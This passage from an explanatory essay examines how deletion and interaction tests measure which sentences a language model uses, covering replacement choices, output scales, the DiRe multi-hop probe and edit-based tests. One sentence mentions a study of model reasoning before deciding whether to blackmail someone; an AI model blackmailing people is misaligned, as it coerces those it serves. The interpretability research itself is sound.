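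The method also takes a lot of compute. Their study needed 540 altered datasets and five training runs for each. The method evaluates a whole set of explanations at once, so we can't use it to answer a question about two sentences in one document. Retraining doesn't remove every bias from the comparison either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the resulting benchmark persistently favours blurry importance maps.

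### Training the model to accept missing text

Hase and colleagues instead train the model they want to explain on incomplete texts from the start. Each training batch contains every text twice, once intact and once with a random 5–50% of its tokens kept, both with the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but it made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens and almost eliminated the differences between replacements.

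This training also lowered many faithfulness scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the best explanations found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for the specially trained ones. Hase and colleagues explain that deletions that push confidence to an extreme are easier to find for an ordinary model, because the resulting texts are unfamiliar to it. But the training may also have changed what the models rely on. Training a model to give the same label with only 5% of the text rewards it for using every available copy of the evidence, which could create some of the redundancy that an interaction test would find.

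*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model pretrained to restore randomly masked tokens, so its training inputs already include missing text. The paper defines explanations as faithful only if their scores predict the effects of interventions and the model was trained on, or regularised for, the altered inputs. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2–16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking on performance, because Steerling-8B also has a built-in layer of human-readable concepts.

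Even if a model has been trained on masked text, testing pairs of spans still has two problems. Random masking during training rarely hides two whole sentences and leaves everything else intact, so an input with both sentences masked may still be unusual for the model. And when only one of two duplicate sentences is masked, a model trained to restore masked words may infer it from the other, which would make the test resemble replacing the removed text with samples that fit the remaining text.

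### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less compute than retraining and leaves the model unchanged. They fit a linear adjustment to the model's raw output scores so that its predictions on incomplete inputs match its labels for the full inputs as closely as possible. This often reduced the average skew towards particular labels at least as much as retraining did. The method requires access to the raw scores, and it risks overfitting when there are many possible outputs, as with a language model's vocabulary.

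The correction can change the interaction contrast. Adding the same constant to all four outputs would have no effect, but Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate adjustment for each share of missing input, so the single and joint deletions may receive different constants. The contrast then depends partly on the fitted adjustments, which correct an average skew and may be wrong for a particular pair.

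### Fluent replacements

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* uses a second language model to rewrite the selected tokens, and compares the results with simpler replacements. The researchers replaced 10–50% of the tokens in film-review sentences and tested two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for this task and one trained to follow instructions generally. They counted a text as unfamiliar if the tested model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. The ranges below cover three ways of selecting the tokens, and those in the last row also cover three rewriting models.

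| Replacement | Unfamiliar to fine-tuned model | Unfamiliar to instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Fluent rewriting | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

For the instruction-tuned model, the attribution methods ranked similarly whichever model rewrote the text, while the other replacements produced conflicting rankings. Advice based on older models therefore doesn't carry over. Hase and colleagues found that mask tokens and blocked attention disrupted BERT and RoBERTa the least, but those models were pretrained to fill in masks. General-purpose decoder models, which readers now most often want to explain, resemble the right-hand column more closely.

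A second model that rewrites text to change the prediction may replace praise with criticism. The test then measures the effect of contrary evidence instead of missing evidence. The same problem affects the accuracy comparison by Hase and colleagues, in which averaging over plausible substitutes often gave accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best replacement. They interpret low accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input, but plausible words can also lower accuracy by supporting another label.

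Even a fluent replacement may not be enough. *Thought Branches* (2025) inserted sentences into the reasoning that models write before deciding whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or taken from other reasoning texts had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that the model generated at that point, with the intended meaning, had larger effects in a more consistent direction. This evidence is about text the model wrote, and a source document doesn't have to sound like the model. Still, it suggests that when a well-written substitute has a weak effect, the substitute can be the reason.

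Zeroing the whole input is a poor way to measure how a model behaves without information. Huang and Chan divide the change in output after zeroing some embeddings by the change after zeroing all of them. One would expect a ratio of at most 1, but for one of their two models the average on BoolQ ranged from 1.56 to 2.40 across attribution methods, and was 1.89 for random scores. Either partial removal disturbed the model more than total removal, or zeroing everything left some answers almost unchanged, making the denominator small.

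### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

Even with a perfect replacement, the contrast depends on the scale of the output. Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability. They are 0 when p is 0.5 and have no upper or lower limit. Suppose two sentences each add 2 to the log-odds of an answer, whether or not the other is present. On that scale they don't interact. The other scales give different results, depending on the log-odds with neither sentence:

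| Log-odds with neither | Probability: neither, one, both | Contrast in log-odds | Contrast in probability | Contrast in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018, 0.119, 0.500 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 |
| −2 | 0.119, 0.500, 0.881 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 0 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |

As log-odds increase, probability changes slowly near 0 and 1 and quickly in the middle. Starting from log-odds of −4, the first sentence raises the probability to where it changes faster, so the second has a larger effect, which looks like synergy. Starting from 0, the first sentence covers most of the distance to a probability of 1, so the second has a smaller effect, which looks like redundancy. Effects that add exactly in probability can also appear to interact in log-odds. If the probabilities are 0.5 with neither sentence, 0.7 with either one alone and 0.9 with both, the contrast is zero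 in probability but +0.50 in log-odds.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit additive scores to log-odds because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and a sum of scores can fall outside that range. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences were responsible for most of the answer, and removing both changed the log-odds by close to the sum of their separate effects. Measured in probability, the effect of removing both could still differ considerably from the sum of the separate effects.

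The output scale also affects the earlier comparison of surrogates, in which additive scores fitted the shortest film reviews much better than the shortest HotpotQA inputs. Kang and colleagues used the raw score for the positive label on the reviews, but the average log-probability per token of the original answer on HotpotQA. Questions that need several facts may well involve more interaction, but part of the gap could also arise because log-probability cannot rise above 0.

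Log scales have a weakness in interaction tests because they magnify differences between tiny probabilities. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 with both sentences and 0.1 with either one alone. If its probability with neither is 0.01, the contrast in log-odds is +2.00, but if it is 0.001, the contrast is −0.32. The contrast in probability barely changes, from 0.71 to 0.70. The sign of the log-odds contrast therefore depends on how unlikely the answer is when both sentences are deleted, which is the input on which the model is least reliable.

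### Counting label changes

Sun and colleagues counted only changes of label, so they missed large shifts in probability that didn't change the label. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, raise the same objection to tests of written explanations.

Counting labels can also make independent contributions look like perfect synergy or redundancy. Suppose again that each sentence adds 2 to the log-odds of "yes", and that the model answers "yes" when the log-odds are above 0. If the log-odds start at −3, one sentence raises them to −1 and both raise them to +1, so the model seems to need both. If they start at −1, either sentence is enough. The interaction contrast in labels is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, although each sentence adds 2 to the log-odds in both. A test that records only whether each answer is correct has the same limitation.

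Siegel and colleagues propose total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the labels' probabilities. With two labels, it gives 0.02 for a shift from 49% to 51%, even though the predicted label changes, and 0.48 for a shift from 1% to 49%, where the label stays the same. It measures well how much one edit matters, but it has no sign, so it can't replace the output in an interaction contrast. Suppose deleting one sentence lowers a probability from 0.5 to 0.2, deleting another raises it to 0.8, and deleting both leaves it at 0.5. The effects are additive, but the two single distances sum to 0.6 while the joint distance is 0. The contrast should use the probability of one fixed label in all four runs.

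### The probability of a whole answer

When a model writes its answer freely, the output can be the probability that it would generate the original answer again. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each calculated given the original answer tokens before it. It covers the whole answer and can change even when the wording the model would generate stays the same.

The output scale can create an interaction between facts that the model never combined. Suppose a model answers "1932, by Ada Hill" to a question about when a bridge opened and who designed it. Sentence A supplies the date and sentence B the name. Each half of the answer has a probability of 0.9 when the sentence that supplies it is present and 0.1 when that sentence is removed.

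| Scale | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | +0.64 |
| Log-odds | 1.45 | −2.31 | −2.31 | −4.60 | +1.48 |
| Log-probability | −0.21 | −2.41 | −2.41 | −4.61 | 0 |

The synergy in the top two rows arises only because the answer counts as preserved when both halves are. Using log-probability removes it, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Scoring each half separately removes it on every scale. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe how to score a statement within the response by calculating its probability given the text of the response before it. The tester must check that this earlier text doesn't contain the fact, or the model could copy it from there when the source sentence is removed.

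The probability of a whole answer also falls when the model would express the same fact in different words. It can stay high even with all the supporting text removed if the model remembers the fact from training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses such memory to explain why removing the selected sentences had a limited effect for every attribution method it tested on biographies.

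### Which disputes further runs can settle

A tester can partly check whether a replacement is distorting the result by repeating the four runs with deletion, with neutral filler of the same length and with several fluent sentences that have no bearing on the answer. Each additional replacement needs only three new runs, because the full text stays the same. A contrast is unlikely to be an artefact of one strange input if it keeps its sign under every replacement and is clearly larger than those of control pairs each time. If the objection from Hase and colleagues is right, contrasts that depend on unfamiliar inputs should also vary more between training runs than those that don't, which can be tested on a classifier small enough to train repeatedly.

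Reporting all four outputs lets readers calculate the contrast on whichever scale they prefer. In the earlier example with outputs of 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, the contrast is +0.20 in probability, +1.39 in log-odds and +0.18 in log-probability, so it indicates synergy on all of these usual scales.

In some cases, the contrast has the same sign on every scale that keeps the outputs in the same order. It is always positive if one sentence alone is no better than neither but still helps when added to the other. It is always negative if each sentence helps alone but adding the weaker one to the stronger doesn't help further. Each version of the bridge example meets one of these conditions. If each sentence helps alone and the two together help more than either, the contrast will be positive on some scales and negative on others. More runs can't settle the sign in that case, because it depends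 on how much weight the scale gives to a particular change in probability. Probability is suited to measuring how often the answer would change, and log-odds are suited to testing whether each sentence adds a fixed amount of evidence.

Experiments can't resolve some disagreements about replacements, because the methods measure different things. In the example of the two matching dates, independent sampling shows that the model ignores sentence A, while sampling replacements that fit the rest of the text shows that A makes B predictable, and both results are correct. A retrained model shows what information remains in a text, whether or not the original model used it.

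## Removing supporting sentences in multi-hop question answering

Multi-hop questions, such as those in HotpotQA, need facts from more than one passage. To test whether a model connects these facts, one can remove the sentences that annotators marked as supplying them and see whether the model still answers correctly. This is the most direct deletion test of that ability, and it needs no interaction scores. It also goes further than checking whether SPEX's top-scoring groups contain the marked sentences.

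### Disconnected reasoning

In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show how a model can answer a multi-hop question without combining information from different sentences. In their example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. One sentence says the Cold War started in 1947, and another says India became independent in 1947. A careful reader takes the year from the first sentence and uses it to find the second. But only one sentence in the text gives a date for a country's independence, so a model can answer "India" from that sentence alone.

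A model can even identify both supporting sentences by looking separately for one about the start of the Cold War and one about independence. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning. They treat connecting the facts as a minimum requirement for good multi-hop reasoning, not a full definition, because which combinations are meaningful depends on the question.

### The DiRe probe

Their DiRe probe (short for "disconnected reasoning") measures how much of a model's score survives when it never sees all the supporting facts together. For a question with two supporting paragraphs, it works as follows:

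1. Run the model on the full text and score its answer.
2. Remove the first supporting paragraph and record the model's answer and its confidence.
3. Restore that paragraph, remove the second one and record the same two things.
4. Keep whichever of the two new answers has the higher confidence, and score it.
5. Take the lower of the scores from steps 1 and 4 as the part of the score that disconnected reasoning can explain. Credit the rest of the original score to multi-fact reasoning.

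Choosing the more confident answer is a trivial way to combine two runs, so it can't supply a missing connection. A model that judges each paragraph separately and reports its best answer also loses nothing by it, because every paragraph appears in at least one of the two runs. Trivedi and colleagues built such a model as a check, and it scored almost the same on the probe as on the ordinary test.

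Three supporting facts can be split into two groups in three ways. The probe removes each group in turn and counts the answer as disconnected if any split recovers it.

XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, where F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer. Only 17.5 of those points came from multi-fact reasoning. A much simpler recurrent network scored 60.2 overall but about the same on multi-fact reasoning, so most of XLNet's improvement came from answering better without connecting facts. Fine-tuning the models on 1% or 5% of the altered texts barely changed the results, which makes unfamiliar input a less likely explanation. These figures are out of date, but the method and its weaknesses are still relevant to newer tests.

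One weakness is that step 4 depends on the model's confidence. Suppose XLNet answers "India" with 0.6 confidence when the Cold War sentence is missing, and "Korea" with 0.7 confidence when the India sentence is missing. The probe keeps "Korea" and attributes the original answer to multi-fact reasoning, although one sentence was enough to produce it.

### The contrastive sufficiency test

A model that doesn't connect facts also doesn't notice when one is missing. Without the Cold War sentence, it may still answer "India" and offer a sentence about a war that began in 1950 as the other supporting fact, even though the years don't match. Trivedi and colleagues built a second test on this idea, which turns each two-fact question into three versions:

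| Version | Removed from the text | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First supporting fact | Insufficient |
| 2 | Second supporting fact | Insufficient |
| 3 | One irrelevant fact | Sufficient |

Removing an irrelevant fact from the third version gives all three versions the same number of facts, so the model can't use the count as a clue. The model must correctly judge whether the facts in each version are sufficient, then answer the question from the third. One wrong judgement gives a score of zero, so a model can't score by always responding "sufficient".

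A model could still pass without connecting the facts, by checking separately for a sentence about the Cold War and one about independence. To estimate how high a model could score this way, Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on probes of both the original and the transformed dataset. It scored 59.8 F1 on the original and 40.7 on the transformed one. The 19-point difference shows that disconnected reasoning scores lower on the new test, not that any model had become better at connecting facts, and 40.7 is still a high score to reach without connecting them.

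The sufficiency labels seem mostly correct. Crowd workers checked 115 irrelevant paragraphs and found only two that could replace a removed fact. However, *ChainCheck* (2026) warns that near-perfect scores on tests of this general kind can hide sensitivity to how the tests were built.

### What surviving and lost answers show

Inferences from deletion can be wrong in either direction. The table shows five ways a model could answer "India" when it has the full text. Wrong answers are assumed to have lower confidence than right ones.

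| How the model answers | Without Cold War sentence | Without India sentence | Without both | DiRe result | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the two years | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Connected | +1 |
| Reads only the India sentence | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Disconnected | 0 |
| Matches the years if it can, otherwise guesses from the India sentence | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Disconnected | 0 |
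| Remembers the answer from training | Right | Right | Right | Disconnected | 0 |
| Reads the India sentence, but answers only if the text mentions the Cold War | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Connected | +1 |

A model that can answer without a fact may still use that fact when it is present. Deleting the Cold War sentence gives the same results for a model that always ignores it and a model that guesses only when it is missing. If the answer doesn't change, the sentence wasn't necessary, but telling these two models apart requires other evidence, such as internal measurements.

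Conversely, a model that fails when a fact is removed may have used that fact only as a cue, not as a step in its reasoning. The last model in the table uses the words "Cold War" only as a sign that the text is relevant and doesn't use the year. Even the full interaction contrast can't distinguish it from a model that matches the years. An edit could distinguish them by changing the start of the Cold War to 1960 and adding a sentence that says Nigeria became independent that year. A model that matches the years should switch its answer to "Nigeria", while one that only looks for the cue wouldn't be expected to.

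### Deletion tests on models from 2026

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, tested three recent models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) by removing one supporting fact at a time. They used only the questions that a model answered correctly from the full text. For each question, they calculated the share of supporting facts whose removal made the answer wrong, then averaged these shares over questions to get what they call the behavioural necessity rate. For example, a question scores 1/3 if removing only one of its three supporting facts makes the answer wrong.

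The table shows percentages averaged over the three models. MuSiQue combines simpler questions into ones with two to four steps, and 2WikiMultiHopQA draws on several Wikipedia articles. The last two datasets add false chains of evidence to existing questions.

| Dataset | Necessity rate | Accuracy, full text | Similar amount of background removed | One supporting fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
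| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| FalseCoTQA (from MuSiQue) | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors (from HotpotQA) | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

Removing background text had little effect on most datasets, so shorter inputs alone don't explain the losses. But most correct answers stayed correct when a supporting fact was removed.

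Disconnected reasoning alone can't explain a rate as low as 16.6%. Suppose a question has two supporting facts and one of them states the answer. A model that reads only that fact fails when it is removed but succeeds when the other fact is removed, so its necessity rate is 50%. A much lower rate means that models often still gave the answer after the text stating it was removed. They may have remembered it, guessed it, or found it elsewhere. In HotpotQA, Tao and colleagues removed only the marked sentences, so the rest of the paragraph was still available.

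They then rebuilt the questions to close these routes. They replaced the names with invented ones, split some facts into pieces that the model must combine, and added complete but wrong chains of evidence. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at Harbor Museum, and his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum. The model can no longer answer just by finding a sentence about a manuscript in a museum.

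On the 790 rebuilt MuSiQue questions, the necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. In a smaller experiment on 73 questions, the researchers made the changes in steps. The rate was 23.3% for the original questions, 57.9% after they changed the names and rewrote the evidence, and 91.3% after they also added the wrong chains. About half of the rise therefore came before they added competing answers, which is consistent with a large role for memory.

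The high necessity rate is weaker evidence of connection than it looks. Deleting the sentence about the son leaves the nephew's chain as the most complete one, and that chain leads to a wrong answer. A model that followed any complete chain would therefore also fail after the deletion.

Accuracy on the full text is more informative. Every rebuilt question has at least one wrong chain per step, so choosing among complete chains at random would give the right answer at most about a third of the time. The three models scored 68.5–83.5%. Matching the word "son" identifies the manuscript, but finding the museum requires using the title to connect one sentence to another. The way the questions were rebuilt could still have helped the models, because the correct facts always went into the passages that had held the original evidence.

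Tao and colleagues also built 216 questions with prompts of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens and tested 16 models on them. Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5% and Kimi K2.6, the weakest, 26.1%. On the benchmark questions they started from, the same models all scored between 58.3% and 72.2%. Those original questions were multiple-choice, but the best and worst models were still 59.2 points apart when the new questions used that format too.

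### Answers known from training

Running a model without documents gives a rough measure of how many questions it can answer from memory. In *CUE-R*, Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of 200 HotpotQA questions correctly without text and 58% with retrieved text. If the questions it answered correctly without text were also among those it answered correctly with text, memory alone could account for up to 38% of its correct answers with text. *CRiT-QA* (2026) gives an example of a language model answering a multi-hop question without context, and warns that benchmark questions may have leaked into training data.

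The size of this effect depends on the prompt. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) found that accuracy without documents was below 2% on two-fact MuSiQue questions for every model they tested. They concluded that the models relied on the documents. But most of the models responded that the question was unanswerable, so they may have remembered an answer without giving it. A remembered answer might still influence the response when documents are present.

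Memory can also make a model that connects facts look as if it doesn't. A model that remembers the year the Cold War started can combine it with the sentence about India. Removing the Cold War sentence then changes nothing. Trivedi and colleagues concede that their probe unfairly penalises such a model. They expect their sufficiency test to be fairer, because a model that connects facts should be better at recognising that the text is incomplete.

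Search systems create a similar test by accident when they fail to retrieve some of the evidence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) used questions that each need two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten retrieved passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of a 50-question sample correctly from ten passages, despite instructions to use only the text and not to answer if the text was insufficient. If the sample was typical, at least two-thirds of the correct answers came without the full evidence. Some of these may have been guesses, since 21 of the questions asked for comparisons.

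### Failing to find a fact and failing to connect it

A model can get a multi-hop question wrong because it misses one of the facts or because it fails to connect them. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these failures by testing five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on MuSiQue and on NeoQA, a dataset about invented news events. Each input had 18 documents, two of which held the needed facts. The researchers placed these two at the beginning, middle or end of the input.

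On MuSiQue, the position of the two documents in the input affected accuracy more than the distance between them. Moving both documents to a different third of the input changed accuracy by 8.3 percentage points on average, while varying the distance between them within one third changed it by 1.9 points. Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of questions correctly with both documents at the beginning, 18.7% with both in the middle, and 21.5% with one at the beginning and one in the middle. Zhang and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect", meaning that the less visible fact limits performance.

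Needing to find both documents explains most of this drop. Suppose the model finds each document independently, with a probability that depends only on its position, and always answers correctly when it finds both. The two accuracies with both documents in the same third then imply an accuracy of √(0.297 × 0.187), or 23.6%, when the documents are in different thirds. The observed accuracy is 21.5%, about two points lower but still above the 18.7% for the weaker position.

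Zhang and colleagues tested whether models were failing to find the facts by adding an instruction that named the two relevant documents. This raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points when both documents were at the end of the input. They conclude that finding evidence is the main bottleneck, but acknowledge that naming the documents also makes the rest of the task easier by narrowing the search.

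Results with only the two relevant documents suggest that this explanation is incomplete. With both documents in the middle, Ministral-8B scored 18.7% without the instruction, 26.5% with it, and 37.4% when the other 16 documents were removed. The instruction closed less than half of the gap. Even with only the relevant documents, no model scored above 44.7% on two-fact MuSiQue questions. Strict scoring accounts for some of the errors, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that looser scoring would add 8 to 15 points. At least 40% of the answers would still be wrong, and some of these errors may be failures to connect the facts.

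Reasoning before answering helped but didn't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with its "thinking" mode on and off. With the mode on, its accuracy stayed high even when the instruction named the wrong documents, but it wrote about six times as much text on NeoQA. According to the paper's main text, it was at least as accurate with all 18 documents as with only two, but according to the appendix, the extra documents lowered its accuracy on MuSiQue. Naming the right documents still improved its MuSiQue results by 2.6 to 5.3 points when both were in the same third, so it apparently still overlooked some of them.

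Irrelevant text also makes larger models less accurate. In *Bactrainus*, Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025) gave Llama 3.1 models either the supporting facts from HotpotQA or all the candidate paragraphs. Answer F1 was 17 to 21 points lower with all the paragraphs, across the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Their best system selects paragraphs, then sentences, and answers from what remains. It reached 89.0 F1, 17 points above XLNet.

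That improvement doesn't show how much the system connects facts. Its paragraph selection scored 98.2 F1, but XLNet had already scored 91.2 F1 on the DiRe probe for the same task without receiving both supporting paragraphs together.

### One-hop and two-hop questions in long texts

Banerjee and colleagues compared one-hop and two-hop questions about texts of up to a million characters. They planted a sentence in the text, for example, that a character named Stuart has been vegan for years. The one-hop question asks who can't eat fish-based meals, and the two-hop question asks who can't eat brandade, a dish that contains fish. The table shows how many of 16 answers were correct when the models gave only an answer.

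| Model | One-hop, 10,000 characters | Two-hop, 10,000 characters | One-hop, 1 million characters | Two-hop, 1 million characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Two-hop questions were harder for several models, and much harder for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the longest text. With 16 cases per cell, differences of one or two answers mean little. More importantly, the second hop is knowledge about food, not another sentence in the text. The results therefore show how well a model recognises a relevant sentence when the question uses different words, but not whether it connects two passages.

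In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues did plant two separate facts and asked questions that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly at every length up to a million characters. But they deliberately made the surrounding sentences hard to confuse with the planted ones, so a model might find the answer by looking for the only sentence of the right kind, as in the Cold War example. Banerjee and colleagues didn't remove either fact to check this.

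They also added a second sentence to the food questions that stated the missing knowledge, and asked the models to cite the lines they used. GPT-5 cited the sentence about the character in 95.1% of cases and the new sentence in 98.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited them in 64.6% and 21.4% of cases. A model that has already learned what brandade contains doesn't need the second sentence, so a low citation rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to connect the two.

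Replacing the second sentence with one that contradicts common knowledge forces a model to follow the text to give the expected answer. A correct answer is then better evidence that the model used the second sentence than a correct answer to the original version, which it could have given from memory. With this replacement, GLM-5.2's accuracy fell only from 79% to 72%, while that of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 28% to 8%.

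## What a measured interaction leaves open about the model's computation

A deletion test records only a model's outputs, so it cannot establish which steps inside the model produced them. Even if the contrast measured for two supporting sentences is large, keeps its sign under several replacements and exceeds the contrasts of matched control pairs, it does not show that the model used one sentence to make sense of the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same distinction between behavioural interpretability, which treats a model as a black box, and mechanistic interpretability, which examines how it computes its outputs.

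### Two mechanisms with identical outputs

A model must say in which country the director of the film *Harbour Lights* was born. The text contains three relevant sentences:

- A: "Anna Reed directed *Harbour Lights* in Oslo."
- B: "Anna Reed was born in Norway."
- C: "Paul Grant was born in Chile."

The tester keeps C and deletes A, B or both. The probability of "Norway" is 0.002 with neither sentence, 0.12 with either one alone and 0.88 with both. The contrast is 0.88 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.002 ≈ +0.64, which looks like strong synergy.

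A model could produce these outputs without connecting A to B. Suppose its log-odds for "Norway" start at −6, and "Oslo" in A and "Norway" in B each add 4, whether or not the other sentence is there. The log-odds are then −6 with neither sentence, −2 with either one alone and 2 with both, which correspond to the four probabilities. The synergy appears only when the model converts the log-odds to probabilities.

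Another model uses the director's name in A to find the sentence that gives this person's birthplace, which is B. With both sentences present, it gives "Norway" a probability of 0.88. With either one missing, it usually answers that the text doesn't say, but it answers "Norway" with a probability of 0.12. With both missing, it almost never answers "Norway". Following the link from A to B doesn't determine how often a model answers "Norway" when a sentence is missing, so a model that follows it could have these probabilities or others.

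The four runs can't distinguish the two models. Switching to log-odds doesn't help, because the contrast is then 0 for both, even though one of them follows the link. More deletions may not help either, because two models that give the same output for every set of remaining sentences also have the same Shapley interaction scores and the same best surrogate.

### Changing the linking entity

As in the Cold War example, an edit can separate them. The linking entity is the person who appears in both A and B, and the tester can change who that person is without changing the words "Oslo" and "Norway".

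| Edit | Model that adds independent cues | Model that uses A to find B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Norway | Norway |
| A names Paul Grant as the director | Norway | Chile |
| B and C swap countries | Norway | Chile |
| A and B both name Maria Silva instead of Anna Reed | Norway | Norway |

The last edit is a control that changes the names but keeps the link, so a model that follows the link should keep its answer. The edits must leave the other cues unchanged. If the tester also moved the film from Oslo to Santiago, the model that adds cues might switch to Chile too.

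A model can pass this test without using the link as intended. It might give the birthplace of whichever person the text mentions most often, and naming Paul Grant in A changes which person that is. If the text had an extra sentence about a novel by Anna Reed, it would mention both people equally often after the edit, so this shortcut would not determine an answer.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) ran a test of this type on 405 questions in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*. Each question describes a network of links in words and asks which of two candidates is reachable from a starting point. The edit redirects one link so that the original answer becomes unreachable and the other candidate becomes reachable. A search algorithm confirmed each new answer. Another 95 questions had redundant paths, so no single edit could change the answer.

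The tests used models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written steps. One was a version of GPT-2 trained with COCONUT, which gradually replaces the written steps with these vectors. Over ten passes through the training data, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of its correct answers that followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Guessing between two candidates would give about 50%, so by the end the model mostly kept its old answer.

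The edited texts might have confused the model, so Jin and colleagues also made edits that preserved the correct answer. On 345 questions that allowed both types of edit, accuracy late in training was 96.81% when the correct answer stayed the same and 20.87% when it changed. The models were small, with at most about a billion parameters, and were trained specifically for this task, but the result still shows that accuracy can rise while the model's answer depends less on the link.

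### Adding a second chain

Adding a complete second chain of facts to a prompt makes shortcuts less useful, as the false chains did in the rebuilt MuSiQue questions. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used prompts with sentences such as "[A] is a species in the genus [B]" and "The genus [B] belongs to the family [C]", filled with invented names. Llama2-7B could answer when the prompt contained only one chain, but adding one distracting chain halved the probability of the correct answer and made the wrong ending about as likely as the right one.

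To see what could cause this, they trained a network of three layers on prompts with five chains. It learned two mechanisms in succession:

1. **Guessing.** The network collects the names that come second in a premise and cancels those that also come first in another. Only the endings of the chains remain, and it picks one at random. With a single chain, this always gives the right answer.
2. **Sequential query.** The network finds the premise that begins with the name in the question, copies the name it leads to, and uses that name to search again. This works with any number of chains.

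After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, Llama2-7B also handled prompts with up to five chains. Guo and colleagues had predicted this from the sequential query, and they take it as strong evidence that the large model had switched mechanisms in the same way. But this evidence is behavioural, and a different mechanism for following links could generalise just as well.

### What a contrast of zero leaves open

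A contrast of zero doesn't show that a model processes two sentences separately. The model that looks up the director's birthplace has a contrast of zero in log-odds, although it needs A to find B.

Some joint computations are additive. Suppose a theatre sold 3 tickets on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, with each figure in its own sentence, and the question asks for the total. If the measured output is the model's numerical answer, and the model treats a missing day as zero, the contrast is 8 − 3 − 5 + 0 = 0, even though the model has to combine the two numbers to add them.

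A fallback can hide a connection too. In the Cold War example, the contrast was also zero for the model that matched the years when it could and otherwise guessed from the India sentence.

A zero contrast therefore shows only that the two deletions have additive effects in one context and on one scale.

### The case for finding the combinations first

Developers of interaction scores can reply that they never set out to describe mechanisms. Butler and colleagues present ProxySPEX as a way to answer the question "what combinations of inputs matter?" They call answering it a vital precursor and complement to research on how a model computes with those inputs.

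Deletions are a good starting point for long documents, because a text of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs, too many for anyone to write careful edits for them all. A researcher can then examine the ten pairs with the strongest interactions first. But this list would omit any pair whose contrast is zero for one of the reasons above, so pairs missing from it may still be connected.

Butler and colleagues also warn that when their fitted trees predict the outputs poorly, the interactions may not represent the model's reasoning. The two models in the film example show that this can also be true when the trees predict perfectly. ProxySPEX would get identical data from both models, so it would return the same interactions for both.

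### Interventions inside the model

Researchers can also intervene on the computation directly. In activation patching, they run a model on two inputs and copy an internal vector from one run into the other. If the output changes as a proposed mechanism predicts, the vector probably carries the information that mechanism uses.

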